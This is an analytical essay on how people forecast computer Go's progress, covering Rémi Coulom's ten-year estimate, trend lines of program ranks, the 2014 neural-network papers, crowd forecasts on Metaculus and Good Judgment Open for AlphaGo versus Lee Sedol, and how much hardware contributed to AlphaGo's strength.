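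Even so, AlphaGo needed more than the search and hardware Hsu had in mind. He described the essence of brute force as substituting search for judgment, but AlphaGo used neural networks to supply much of the judgment. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis wrote that traditional brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go". Hsu had wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, but according to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

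## Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" and the trend lines of 2011 to 2015

In March 2014 the French programmer Rémi Coulom entered his program Crazy Stone in the UEC Cup, a yearly computer tournament in Tokyo whose two finalists each play a professional. Coulom had introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, so few people knew the subject better. Crazy Stone lost the final to Zen, but then beat the 9-dan professional Norimoto Yoda with four handicap stones. Alan Levinovitz, covering the event for Wired in *The Mystery of Go* (2014), asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied. "But I do not like to make predictions."

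AlphaGo beat Fan Hui nineteen months after the Yoda game and Lee Sedol two years after it. Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years" was therefore about eight years too long, but too vague to rule out an early win. If he meant a 50 percent chance of a win by March 2024, with the same chance of success each year, the chance of a win within two years was about 13 percent (1 − 0.5^0.2).

Nobody seems to have found the remark surprising in 2014. The American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) summarised the article the next day and left out the forecast. Levinovitz thought ten years might be too optimistic. Programs had made little progress in the previous year, and he wondered whether they would need another breakthrough as big as Monte Carlo tree search. The programmers he met agreed that computers would eventually win, but many Go players doubted even that.

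### From one programmer to "most AI researchers"

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, people repeated the ten-year estimate without mentioning Coulom or his doubts. Silver and Hassabis attributed it to experts. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that "many" had expected computers to need at least another ten years to beat a champion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, referred to "many experts", while the article itself attributed the expectation of close to a decade to "most AI researchers".

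The forecast had become more popular and firmer, changing from a guess at the likely date ("maybe ten years") to a minimum ("at least another ten years"). Most AI researchers had never worked on Go, so a claim about what they expected would need a survey to support it.

The day before the Lee Sedol match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that he knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go. He named Coulom as one person who had predicted a decade, but thought the broader claim that experts expected this arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls".

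Others also guessed about ten years. On a Go forum, yoyoma had reported programs' latest ranks in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*. In June 2011 palapiku, another member of that forum, thought better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off. In March 2012 Ingo Althofer asked the same forum, in *Provocative Question*, how far programs would go. A member called Laman guessed that a program would first beat a professional without a handicap in about ten years. Someone commenting on a blog's copy of the Wired article also thought that ten more years "should do the trick", but added that the small budgets for Go research made it hard to predict.

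These were only a few guesses by amateurs, but they suggest that DeepMind had not invented the ten-year view. The predicted date also stayed ten years away, as the forecasts of 2011, 2012 and 2014 pointed to 2021, 2022 and 2024.

### Shorter forecasts, and one about a ceiling

Hiroshi Yamashita, developer of the Go program Aya (Chessprogramming wiki, *Hiroshi Yamashita*), made the most accurate forecast of the period. According to Brundage, Yamashita extended the 2011 trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage counted this as one year off, since the Lee Sedol match came in 2016.

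Brundage also asked Michael Bowling about Go at an AI conference in early 2015. Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said superhuman play would take five years at most. His forecast was easier to get right than a specific date, because a win at any time before 2020 would have confirmed it, but it still contradicted the view that Go was a decade away.

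Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for video games, described a meeting of game-AI experts at around the same time. They generally agreed that Google, or someone else, could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. In Brundage's account, they gave no date, but their forecast was useful because a trend drawn from the work of one or two programmers at a time is weak evidence of what a large company could do.

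All three forecasts come from an essay Brundage wrote after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Before the win was announced, he and others had argued on Twitter that Coulom was too pessimistic, and he may have remembered the people who agreed with him better than those who did not. His three examples, like Coulom's remark, are not a survey, but they do show that experts disagreed.

In a table of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) put Zen at 6-dan in fast games in 2012 and estimated that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

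Some programmers expected progress to stop. Althofer recalled in March 2012 that several Monte Carlo programmers had told him, one and two years earlier, that the method would soon reach some threshold. He had believed them, but after that month's results he no longer knew what to expect. "The heavens for computer go seem to be open," he wrote. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) acknowledged in *Go-bot, go* (the printed version of *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*) that progress had slowed over the past few years. They believed that Monte Carlo programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, but they named no year.

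### Extending the line

Anyone could have repeated Yamashita's exercise with public data. The best series starts in 2009, because earlier measurements are unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites David Fotland's warning that programs seldom played in human tournaments before they joined KGS, and so had no proper ratings. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* listed Zen's KGS rank as 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in early 2012.

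The usual way to draw a straight line through such points is to choose the one with the smallest total of squared errors. For these four it is

rank = 3.25 + 1.3 × (year − 2010.5).

The line rises 1.3 dan a year and reaches 9-dan, the top KGS rank, at 2010.5 + 5.75/1.3, or about the end of 2014. The forum member hyperpape considered KGS 9-dan a close, though not quite reliable, guide to professional strength. A more cautious forecaster might have started from 5-dan in 2012 and assumed a gain of one dan a year, reaching 9-dan in 2016.

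Handicap games give a separate estimate. Computer-go.info counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½, because the weaker player would have placed one stone anyway by moving first, but gains about half a stone when the opponent gives up the usual compensation for moving second. Crazy Stone beat Yoda with a four-stone handicap in March 2014, which puts it about 3.5 stones below him at that time. At one stone a year, it would catch up with him in September 2017.

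| Starting point | Assumed improvement | Target | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's KGS ranks, 2009–2012 | 1.3 dan a year | KGS 9-dan | End of 2014 |
| Zen at 6-dan in 2012 (Bostrom's figure) | 1 dan a year | 9-dan | 2015 |
| Zen at 5-dan in 2012 | 1 dan a year | KGS 9-dan | 2016 |
| Crazy Stone, 3.5 stones below Yoda in March 2014 | 1 stone a year | Level with Yoda | September 2017 |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, in the middle of this range. All of the calculations give dates well before Coulom's 2024, and even before 2022, the earliest year that Bostrom's "decade" could mean. But each calculation rests on assumptions that a careful forecaster had reason to doubt.

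### The slowdown

Go programs did not keep improving at their 2009 to 2012 pace. Forum members had predicted their progress well at first. In a June 2011 poll in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, half of the 30 voters predicted that a program would consistently hold 6-dan in six months to a year, and Zen did it after nine months.

In March 2012, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012) asked the same question about 7-dan. Of the 27 voters, 22 expected computers to reach it within two years. Hyperpape commented that even two years would be a major slowdown. Zen reached 7-dan on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind's announcement and nearly four years after the poll. Nobody had voted for the correct option, between three and five years.

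Handicap games against professionals show the same thing. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with four stones in March 2012. Crazy Stone needed four stones against Yoshio Ishida in 2013 and four again against Yoda in 2014. The programmers who had warned Althofer of a threshold were roughly right about Monte Carlo search on its own, though they expected the threshold too early.

The fitted line put Zen at 9-dan by the end of 2014, but by then no program on KGS had passed 6-dan. AlphaGo arrived close to the date the line gave, though it used a new method and the trend had already broken. Yamashita's accuracy was therefore partly luck, since he forecast steady progress and progress instead stalled and then jumped.

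Brundage accepted that the slowdown would have led Yamashita to predict a later date, but doubted that any such extrapolation would have given ten years or more. The result depends on how much of the series one uses. Zen first held 3-dan in August 2010, and the record was 6-dan when Wired's article appeared in May 2014. At that rate of three grades in 45 months, a program would reach 9-dan after another 45 months, in February 2018. Someone who looked only at the period since March 2012 would have seen no improvement and could have defended almost any date.

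Coulom's guess required programs to gain 3.5 stones in ten years, or 0.35 a year. Between March 2012 and January 2016 they improved more slowly, gaining one dan in 46 months, or 0.26 a year. At that pace, they would have reached 9-dan in late 2023, within a few months of Coulom's date. His forecast was sensible for programs like his own, but he mistakenly left out the chance that something better would replace them.

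### Unequal stones and a single game

KGS ranks overstated the programs' strength because most of their games were fast. A typical setting gave each side 15 seconds a move, which hurts a person's play more than a computer's. Yoyoma estimated that programs played about one stone worse at slower speeds. With programs improving by one dan a year, that correction alone delays the projected date by about a year.

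Stones and ranks may not match one to one either. A contributor to the forum thread *When a pro really tries* estimated that nine handicap stones made up for a difference of about eleven ranks. If so, Crazy Stone's 3.5 stones were worth 4.3 ranks, and at one rank a year the program would have caught up with Yoda in the summer of 2018.

This line also starts from a single game against Yoda. If Crazy Stone really needed five stones to play him on equal terms, and one stone is worth 230 Elo points (the gap that Silver and colleagues used for an amateur dan), it would still have won with four stones about once in five games. Yoda beat Zen, the tournament winner, in the event's other game. The line's starting point could therefore easily be wrong by a stone, and its end by a year.

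### Champions above the scale

A forecast of when a program would beat the world champion must also account for the gap between a champion and an ordinary professional. Forum members' estimates of this gap differed by several stones. In *When a pro really tries*, one member thought a nine-stone handicap would make an average KGS 1-dan a match for Lee Sedol. Marcel Grünauer replied that nine stones would only bring such a player level with a European 6-dan, who could take a handicap of a few stones from an ordinary professional, who could in turn take a few from Lee.

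Zen's later results support Grünauer. In 2016 Zen reached 8-dan on KGS, one grade below the top. A member writing in *Zen19K 8d* then guessed that it would rank around 400th among the world's professionals in fast games and 800th in long ones. Yoyoma warned that people may not have taken their games against it seriously. Despite its grade, Zen was evidently a long way from beating the champion.

If Lee was three grades above KGS 9-dan, the fitted line would reach him in early 2017 instead of late 2014. The cautious line, which rises one dan a year from 5-dan in 2012, would reach him in 2019.

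This makes Bostrom's forecast of a decade less odd, but his published rate of one dan a year still supported a shorter one. Zen was 6-dan in 2012. If we take off one grade because the games were fast and put the champion at 12-dan, Zen had seven grades to gain, which would have taken until 2019 at that rate. Ten years would have taken it from 6-dan to 16-dan, four grades above the champion. In Althofer's thread, fwiffo repeated a common estimate that top professionals would need three or four stones against a perfect player, though he suspected it was too low. Taken literally, then, Bostrom's rate would have had programs playing almost perfectly by the time he expected them to beat the champion. He may have simply rounded a cautious guess to a decade.

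### The neural networks of December 2014

By the end of 2014, Monte Carlo programs had visibly stalled, but two papers published that December gave forecasters a reason to expect progress to resume. Both used deep convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere on the board and combine them, layer by layer, into larger ones. The researchers trained these networks on records of human games to predict the expert's next move.

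In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh gave their network the current position but not the preceding moves, so that it could not rely on a simple rule such as playing near the last stone. They also designed it to treat mirror images of a position as equivalent. Their networks picked the expert's move 41.1 percent of the time on one collection of games and 44.4 percent on another. Earlier systems had scored between 25 and 41 percent, depending on the method and the games.

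The improvement in prediction was modest, but the networks also played well, which earlier move predictors had not. In 2003, Erik van der Werf and colleagues found that their predictor consistently lost to GNU Go, a traditional program without Monte Carlo search. They concluded that predicting local moves was not enough for strong play. Without looking ahead, Clark and Storkey's network beat GNU Go in 86 percent of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. It also won some games against Fuego, a strong Monte Carlo program, using a fraction of Fuego's thinking time.

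In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues got much further with a 12-layer network trained on professional games. It predicted the expert's move in 55 percent of positions, as accurately as a human 6-dan, and beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games. It also matched a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move.

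Neither paper showed that a program could beat professionals. A program can find the expert's move as often as a 6-dan player does and still be weaker, because its other moves may include blunders that a 6-dan would never make. GNU Go was weak by the standards of 2014, and matching a Monte Carlo program only meant reaching a level that programs had already reached. Neither paper presented a network for judging who was winning, which AlphaGo later used alongside a network for choosing moves.

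Even so, forecasters should have shortened their estimates, especially those waiting for another breakthrough. The networks could quickly pick out a few plausible moves, which Monte Carlo search did badly, and search could catch the blunders a network makes when it doesn't look ahead. Combining them was the obvious next step. In their introduction, Clark and Storkey described a program that would use learned patterns to discard most moves, then look ahead from the rest.

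They also reported that larger networks nearly always predicted better. Their main constraint was running time, and they concluded that they had not reached the limit of what "merely" scaling up the network could do. This was public evidence, fifteen months before the Lee Sedol match, that an existing technique would improve with more computing power. Google might supply that power. Two of the second paper's four authors worked at DeepMind, which Google had bought that year, and another worked at Google Brain, so the concerted effort that Champandard's experts had in mind had apparently begun.

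It is harder to say how far to shorten the estimate. One reasonable method was to assume that networks would restore the earlier pace of one to 1.3 dan a year. Starting from 6-dan at the end of 2014, programs would then reach KGS 9-dan during 2017. If the champion stood three grades higher, they would reach him between mid-2019 and the end of 2020. Bowling's maximum of five years, which he gave Brundage a few weeks after the papers appeared, fits this calculation well. To forecast March 2016, he would also have had to guess how much a well-funded team could add to the trend.

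MIT Technology Review was bolder that December, running an article whose headline suggested that neural networks were about to beat the strongest human players. Days after the article with Coulom's forecast appeared, an outsider named Alex Lamb had already asked in the comments under the blog's copy whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning for Go. Another reader dismissed this as buzzwords. Lamb defended the question, but he too thought the approach would not match the best existing programs.

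Zen's progress shows that the networks revived the trend outside DeepMind too. Brundage noted reports that they were behind its rise to 7-dan in January 2016, when it ran on a single server with 24 processor cores. The forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC* records that Zen had beaten a professional with a two-stone handicap by the middle of that year, though a strong amateur 6-dan then beat it at the same handicap. The line from the Yoda game, at one stone a year, predicts a gap of about 1.2 stones at that point, compared with the 1.5 that a two-stone handicap counts as. This suggests that one stone a year was a better guide to the next few years than the stall Coulom had just seen. However, Zen's developers could by then borrow from AlphaGo's published design, so the result is not independent evidence of what would have happened without DeepMind.

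## Probability forecasts for AlphaGo, December 2015 to March 2016

Coulom, Bostrom and the forum members mostly gave years, which are hard to score. Forecasts with a probability, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome are available from December 2015. They come from two public websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, where anyone could enter a probability and revise it later. Metaculus was a few months old and had 129 registered users on 1 January 2016, including some duplicates. Good Judgment Open was larger and grew out of a research project that called its most accurate participants superforecasters.

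### The jump in late January

On 22 December 2015, a Metaculus user asked whether a program would beat a professional without a handicap in an official game during 2016. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was still secret. That match could not settle the question because it took place in 2015, but it made a win in 2016 much more likely than outsiders could have known.

A dataset on Hugging Face records how the crowd forecast changed over time. On 23 December, the forecast moved between 17 and 29 percent as the first entries came in. In January it stayed between 30 and 34 percent until the news on 27 January. It was at 32 percent just before the news and had reached 59 percent by the next day. It then climbed slowly to 76 percent on 29 February, the day before the question closed.

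People later remembered a bigger jump. Someone in a 2021 online discussion described a rise from about 20 to 90 percent, while Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), read it as 30 to 90. Alexander's starting figure is about right, and 20 percent fits only the first day. The question's page, Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), gives a final value of 90 percent, with a range of 77 to 96 percent.

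The gap between 76 and 90 percent probably comes from how the dataset averages forecasts. It does not document its method, but the average's slow climb suggests that it still included forecasts made before the news and never revised. If three in ten forecasts were outdated in this way and averaged 32 percent, the rest would need to average 95 percent for the overall figure to be 76. So 90 percent is probably closer to the view of people who were still following the question.

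Alexander thought the forecasters had expected the win over Fan Hui at most a little more than anyone else had. That seems too harsh. If Coulom's forecast is read as an even chance within a decade, it implies a chance of about 7 percent in any single year. The Metaculus crowd gave 2016 more than four times that chance. However, they had a hint, because the question mentioned that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had implied a breakthrough. They were also forecasting a win over any professional, which was easier than beating a champion.

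### Lee Sedol's prediction

Lee Sedol was much more confident that he would win than either crowd was. On 22 February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee (2016) reported Lee Sedol's reasons for the Associated Press in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. He judged from the October match that AlphaGo was still slightly weaker than he was, and he thought it had not had enough time to improve. He was much less sure of winning a match held a year or two later.

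If a player has the same chance p of winning each game, his two predicted scores, 5–0 and 4–1, are equally likely when p⁵ = 5p⁴(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6, or about 83 percent. A player with that chance wins a best-of-five match 96 percent of the time. AlphaGo would then have had about a 4 percent chance of winning the match and about a 1 in 300 chance of winning at least four games, as it did. An 83 percent chance per game also corresponds to a lead of about 280 Elo points, which is large for an opponent he considered only slightly weaker.

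Lee had some grounds for his prediction. A strong player can learn a lot about an opponent from their moves, and at the old rate of about one dan a year, a program would have gained less than half a dan between October and March. But Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* pointed out that he had based his prediction on the five published games, and that the AlphaGo he met in Seoul was much improved.

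AlphaGo may also have been stronger in October than those games suggested. According to the same article, it would choose a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. Once ahead, such a program plays safe moves that a professional could easily mistake for weak ones. He could infer little about the upper limit of its strength from the 5–0 score, because any program from slightly stronger than Fan Hui to far stronger than Lee could have won all five games.

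Lee became less sure the day before the match, after Hassabis explained how the program worked. He now thought it could "imitate human intuition a little bit", according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016), and he worried about making human errors. Hassabis also told reporters that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs and had improved since October. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, Lee still expected to win because AI did not yet seem able to match human intuition, though he accepted that it would beat human players some day.

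Other Go players mostly agreed with him. In a poll in the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of 113 voters chose Lee, 23 chose AlphaGo and ten thought it too close to call. Only 12 picked the correct score, 4–1 to AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 20 percent is a share of votes, not a probability, because voters who each gave Lee a 60 percent chance would all have voted for him. But 64 voters expected him to win 5–0 or 4–1, so many must have been very confident.

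The October result had surprised Go officials, though their recorded comments are reactions rather than forecasts. Park Chi-moon, vice president of the Korean Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go), told the Associated Press that it was "truly shocking". Brundage, who also projected AlphaGo's strength from its hardware, quoted Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, as calling it a "large, sudden jump in strength".

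### The crowds before and during the match

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus favoured AlphaGo, but not by much. On 8 March, the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open's forecast was about 65 percent and had changed little since early February. Metaculus's forecast that day was about 64 percent according to people who later read its chart, and 61 percent according to the Hugging Face dataset.

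The Metaculus forecast peaked at 77 percent on 28 January, then drifted down as the initial excitement passed. Lee's statements had little visible effect on it. It was at 61 percent both on the day he predicted an easy win and on the day he became less sure.

Metaculus forecasters gave AlphaGo a 61 percent chance of winning its best-of-five match against Lee. If the games were independent, that would imply a 56 percent chance of winning each game and a 98 percent chance of winning at least one of five. Yet on a second question, forecasters gave only a 76 or 90 percent chance, depending on which average is used, that any program would beat any professional in 2016. They evidently allowed for a real chance that AlphaGo was so much weaker than Lee that it would lose every game.

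Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) lists a much higher final crowd forecast of 98 percent, from 571 people who made 1,224 forecasts. This figure is not evidence of what people expected before the match, because the question stayed open until 01:00 UTC on 12 March, three hours before the third game. By then AlphaGo had won the first two games, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records, and Lee needed to win all three that remained.

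### The dispute over 20 percent

In 2021 these forecasts came up in an argument about how suddenly AI might advance. In a published discussion between Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who study the risks and timing of advanced AI, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee, and said he had not disagreed at the time and had bet on the same side.

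Readers found probabilities of 65 and 64 percent on the two sites and suggested treating Yudkowsky's claim as false. He replied that both sites were open to everyone, while he had meant superforecasters specifically. As an example, he linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open.

Good Judgment, the company that runs the site, says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that its superforecasters are a specific group, not just anyone who is good at forecasting. It also says that the value of their work comes from combining many forecasts. A few individual comments therefore can't establish what the group as a whole believed.

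At least one superforecaster was even more doubtful than Yudkowsky remembered, giving AlphaGo an 8 percent chance of beating Lee in a February 2016 comment thread on Good Judgment Open. Another user, WJK, noticed that others gave AlphaGo 60 percent or more and asked whether the superforecaster would bet at 3:2, winning $2 if Lee won and paying $3 if AlphaGo did. At 8 percent, that bet has an expected profit of 0.92 × $2 − 0.08 × $3 = $1.60.

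The superforecaster called the odds a "no-brainer" but declined to bet, and admitted that part of the 8 percent was "playing the game". The site ranks people by how much better they do than others, so a forecaster who disagrees with most others and turns out right can rise a lot in the rankings. The superforecaster's real estimate may have been higher than 8 percent.

Neither crowd's recorded forecast was near 20 percent on the eve of the match. One reader noticed a cluster of Metaculus forecasts at 20 percent, but more than 80 percent of the forecasters there gave higher probabilities. Nobody in the dispute produced an average for superforecasters alone, so Yudkowsky's narrower claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

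Another participant argued that his broader point didn't depend on it, because the crowd had been surprised in January instead. The jump from 32 to 59 percent in a day supports this, but less than it seems to, because the December question covered only 2016. Someone who expected a program to beat a professional by 2018 could reasonably have given 32 percent for 2016 alone.

### Scoring the forecasts

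The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower scores are better. Because AlphaGo won the match, a 65 percent forecast of an AlphaGo win scores (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12, and a 20 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats a professional in 2016, Metaculus just before the January news | 32% | 0.46 |
| The same, Metaculus final value | 90% | 0.01 |
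| AlphaGo beats Lee, Good Judgment Open on 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee, Metaculus on 8 March (dataset value) | 61% | 0.15 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee, superforecasters as Yudkowsky recalled them | 20% | 0.64 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee, one superforecaster in February | 8% | 0.85 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee, implied by Lee's own prediction | 4% | 0.93 |

Good Judgment's published scores are twice as large, because they add the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes". On that scale the 65 percent forecast scores 0.245. Metaculus's baseline score gives zero to a forecast that stays at 50 percent throughout. The December forecast scored −4.4, slightly worse than that, because its gains in the final weeks did not quite make up for its losses before the announcement.

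These scores are little evidence of calibration, which is whether events happen as often as a forecaster's probabilities imply. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. The forecaster gets a bad score of 0.64 when they happen and 0.04 when they don't, for an average of 0.16. Twice that is 0.32, the score that AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives for someone who makes forecasts at 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time. That score was roughly middling in the project's tournament.

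If AlphaGo's chance really was 20 percent on the evidence available in early March, 20 percent was the best possible forecast. A forecast of 65 percent would have scored 0.36 on average, more than twice as bad, and would have looked better only because the less likely outcome happened.

The result is moderate evidence for the 65 percent forecast over the 20 percent forecast. It was 0.65/0.20 = 3.25 times as likely if the first was right as if the second was, so someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should afterwards have put about 76 percent on the first. It would take several more such questions to be confident, and they would need to be about different events, since a second question about the same match mostly tests the same belief about AlphaGo's strength.

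### Too little faith in Lee

Once AlphaGo was winning, forecasters overestimated it instead. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 people gave Lee a combined 25 percent chance of winning at least one. He lost the third game but won the fourth on 13 March, as Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported. The combined forecast's Brier score is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56, nearly as bad as that of the 20 percent forecast in the dispute. Its baseline score on Metaculus was −109.

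A 25 percent chance of Lee winning at least one of the three remaining games means about a 9 percent chance in each, if the games are independent. Two losses are weak evidence for a figure that low. Someone who initially treated every chance of AlphaGo winning a game, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely would, after seeing it win twice, give Lee an even chance of taking at least one of the next three. The forecasters had more information, including the result against Fan Hui, but they also knew that Lee had been among the best players in the world for years.

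One event cannot show that the 25 percent forecast was wrong, since events with that probability happen one time in four. But the crowd had earlier put the chance of any program beating any professional in 2016 at 32 percent, and less than two months later it gave one of the world's best players only a 25 percent chance of winning even one of three games.

After losing the fifth game, Lee said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). But in Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), 181 forecasters settled on a 1 percent chance that a human would beat it that year, and nobody did.

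## How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware, data and staff

When Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, told other Go programmers about the win over Fan Hui, one of them, Hideki, praised both the idea of a value network and the "surprising power of the cloud". Forecasters can't predict when someone will have a new idea, but anyone could have known in 2014 that Google had more computers and staff than the one or two people behind a typical Go program. If those resources explain most of AlphaGo's lead, the ten-year forecasts failed mainly because people extrapolated from the progress of small teams using small machines.

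### What DeepMind built

Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict experts' moves, using 160,000 games from the KGS server by players ranked 6-dan to 9-dan. After about three weeks of training on 50 GPUs (graphics processors, which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once), it picked the expert's move 57 percent of the time.

A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it towards the moves that had led to wins. After a day it beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program ranked 2-dan, compared with 11 percent for the best earlier network.

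The value network was harder to train. On human games it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore had the self-play network play 30 million more games against itself and took a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on positions the value network had trained on and 0.234 on new ones. That took another week on 50 GPUs.

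During a game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which adds a bonus to each move's average result. AlphaGo's bonus was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had tried it. At the end of each line of play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

The network trained only on human moves guided AlphaGo's search better than the self-play network did, even though the self-play network was stronger. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a wider range of good moves. Self-play therefore helped AlphaGo mainly by producing the value network.

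Much of AlphaGo's design already existed, including Monte Carlo tree search, Coulom's use of learned move predictions to narrow the search, and the deep networks of 2014. The new parts were the accurate value network for full-size Go, the gain from self-play, and the software that ran slow networks and fast simulations together across many machines.

DeepMind removed AlphaGo's networks to measure how much they added to its playing strength. The versions below all ran on one machine with eight GPUs and 48 CPUs, and took five seconds a move.

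| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2,077 |
| AlphaGo without either network | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| Zen, 8 CPUs | 1,888 |

The two networks together added more than six amateur dan on the same machine, at 230 points per dan. Without them, AlphaGo was two dan weaker than Crazy Stone, whose simulated games used more hand-written Go knowledge. The comparison is slightly unfair to the version without networks, because it could not benefit from the eight GPUs.

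The version of AlphaGo without the value network is the most relevant to forecasters, because it combined two techniques that were public by the end of 2014. It was about two dan stronger than Crazy Stone, and adding the value network gained another two dan.

### More processors

DeepMind also ran AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The last column is the gain in Elo rating per doubling of the number of GPUs since the previous row.

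| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 42 |

The version with 176 GPUs played Fan Hui. The gains are uneven partly because DeepMind changed other settings too. For example, the 64-GPU version ran 12 search threads at once, compared with 40 on the single machine. The gain from the final step is within the margin of error, as the largest version won 53 percent of its games against the version that played Fan Hui.

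Brundage thought this study showed that hardware had played a critical role. He pointed out that with one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. More hardware alone then raised it from amateur to professional level.

His figures are right, but the conclusion depends heavily on that first row. The version that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Extra hardware accounts for 959 of those points (79 percent) if we start from AlphaGo with one GPU, but 402 (33 percent) if we start from AlphaGo with two. A single GPU was probably a bottleneck, because 40 search threads had to share it. Adding a second GPU does not require the resources of a company like Google, so 33 percent seems a better estimate of the big cluster's contribution.

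Brundage would have liked to see Crazy Stone or Zen run on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Nobody is known to have tried this, but a rough calculation suggests that neither program would have caught up. AlphaGo gained an average of 54 rating points per doubling of GPUs between eight and 280. If Crazy Stone had gained 100 points per doubling, running it on 1,920 CPUs, 60 times as many as it had, would have raised its rating to about 2,520, still nearly 400 points below Fan Hui's 2,908.

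Facebook's program darkforest is further evidence against a pure hardware explanation. According to Brundage, one or two people worked on it, and its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on a single machine. It combined neural networks with Monte Carlo search and had gained two or three dan in a few months, but its KGS rank was still only 5-dan. Crazy Stone had reached 6-dan without any GPUs. (The ranked version of darkforest may have used fewer than 64.)

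Zen's later results support the same conclusion. According to Computer-go.info, Zen beat Yongil Ha, a professional 6-dan, in an even game in 2016, within about a year of the Fan Hui match, while running on one server with a single graphics card. It was one fast game, at 30 seconds a move, the card was a new model, and Zen's developers could by then read how AlphaGo worked.

Computing power limited AlphaGo's design. DeepMind tested a larger policy network that averaged its answers over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. It was 57 percent accurate, compared with 55.4 percent for the network AlphaGo used, but each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of five. With the slower network, AlphaGo won only 5 percent of its games against the normal version. On much faster machines, the same change might have made it stronger.

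### Correcting the trend

Brundage argued that AI has several states of the art at once, one for each level of resources. Crazy Stone was the best that a small team could do with a modest machine, and AlphaGo was the best that a large team could do with a huge one. A large team's result will always look like a jump if someone plots it on the trend for small teams. Brundage did not claim that hardware explained all of AlphaGo's lead, but he wanted to correct for hardware, data and effort before judging how far it was ahead of the trend.

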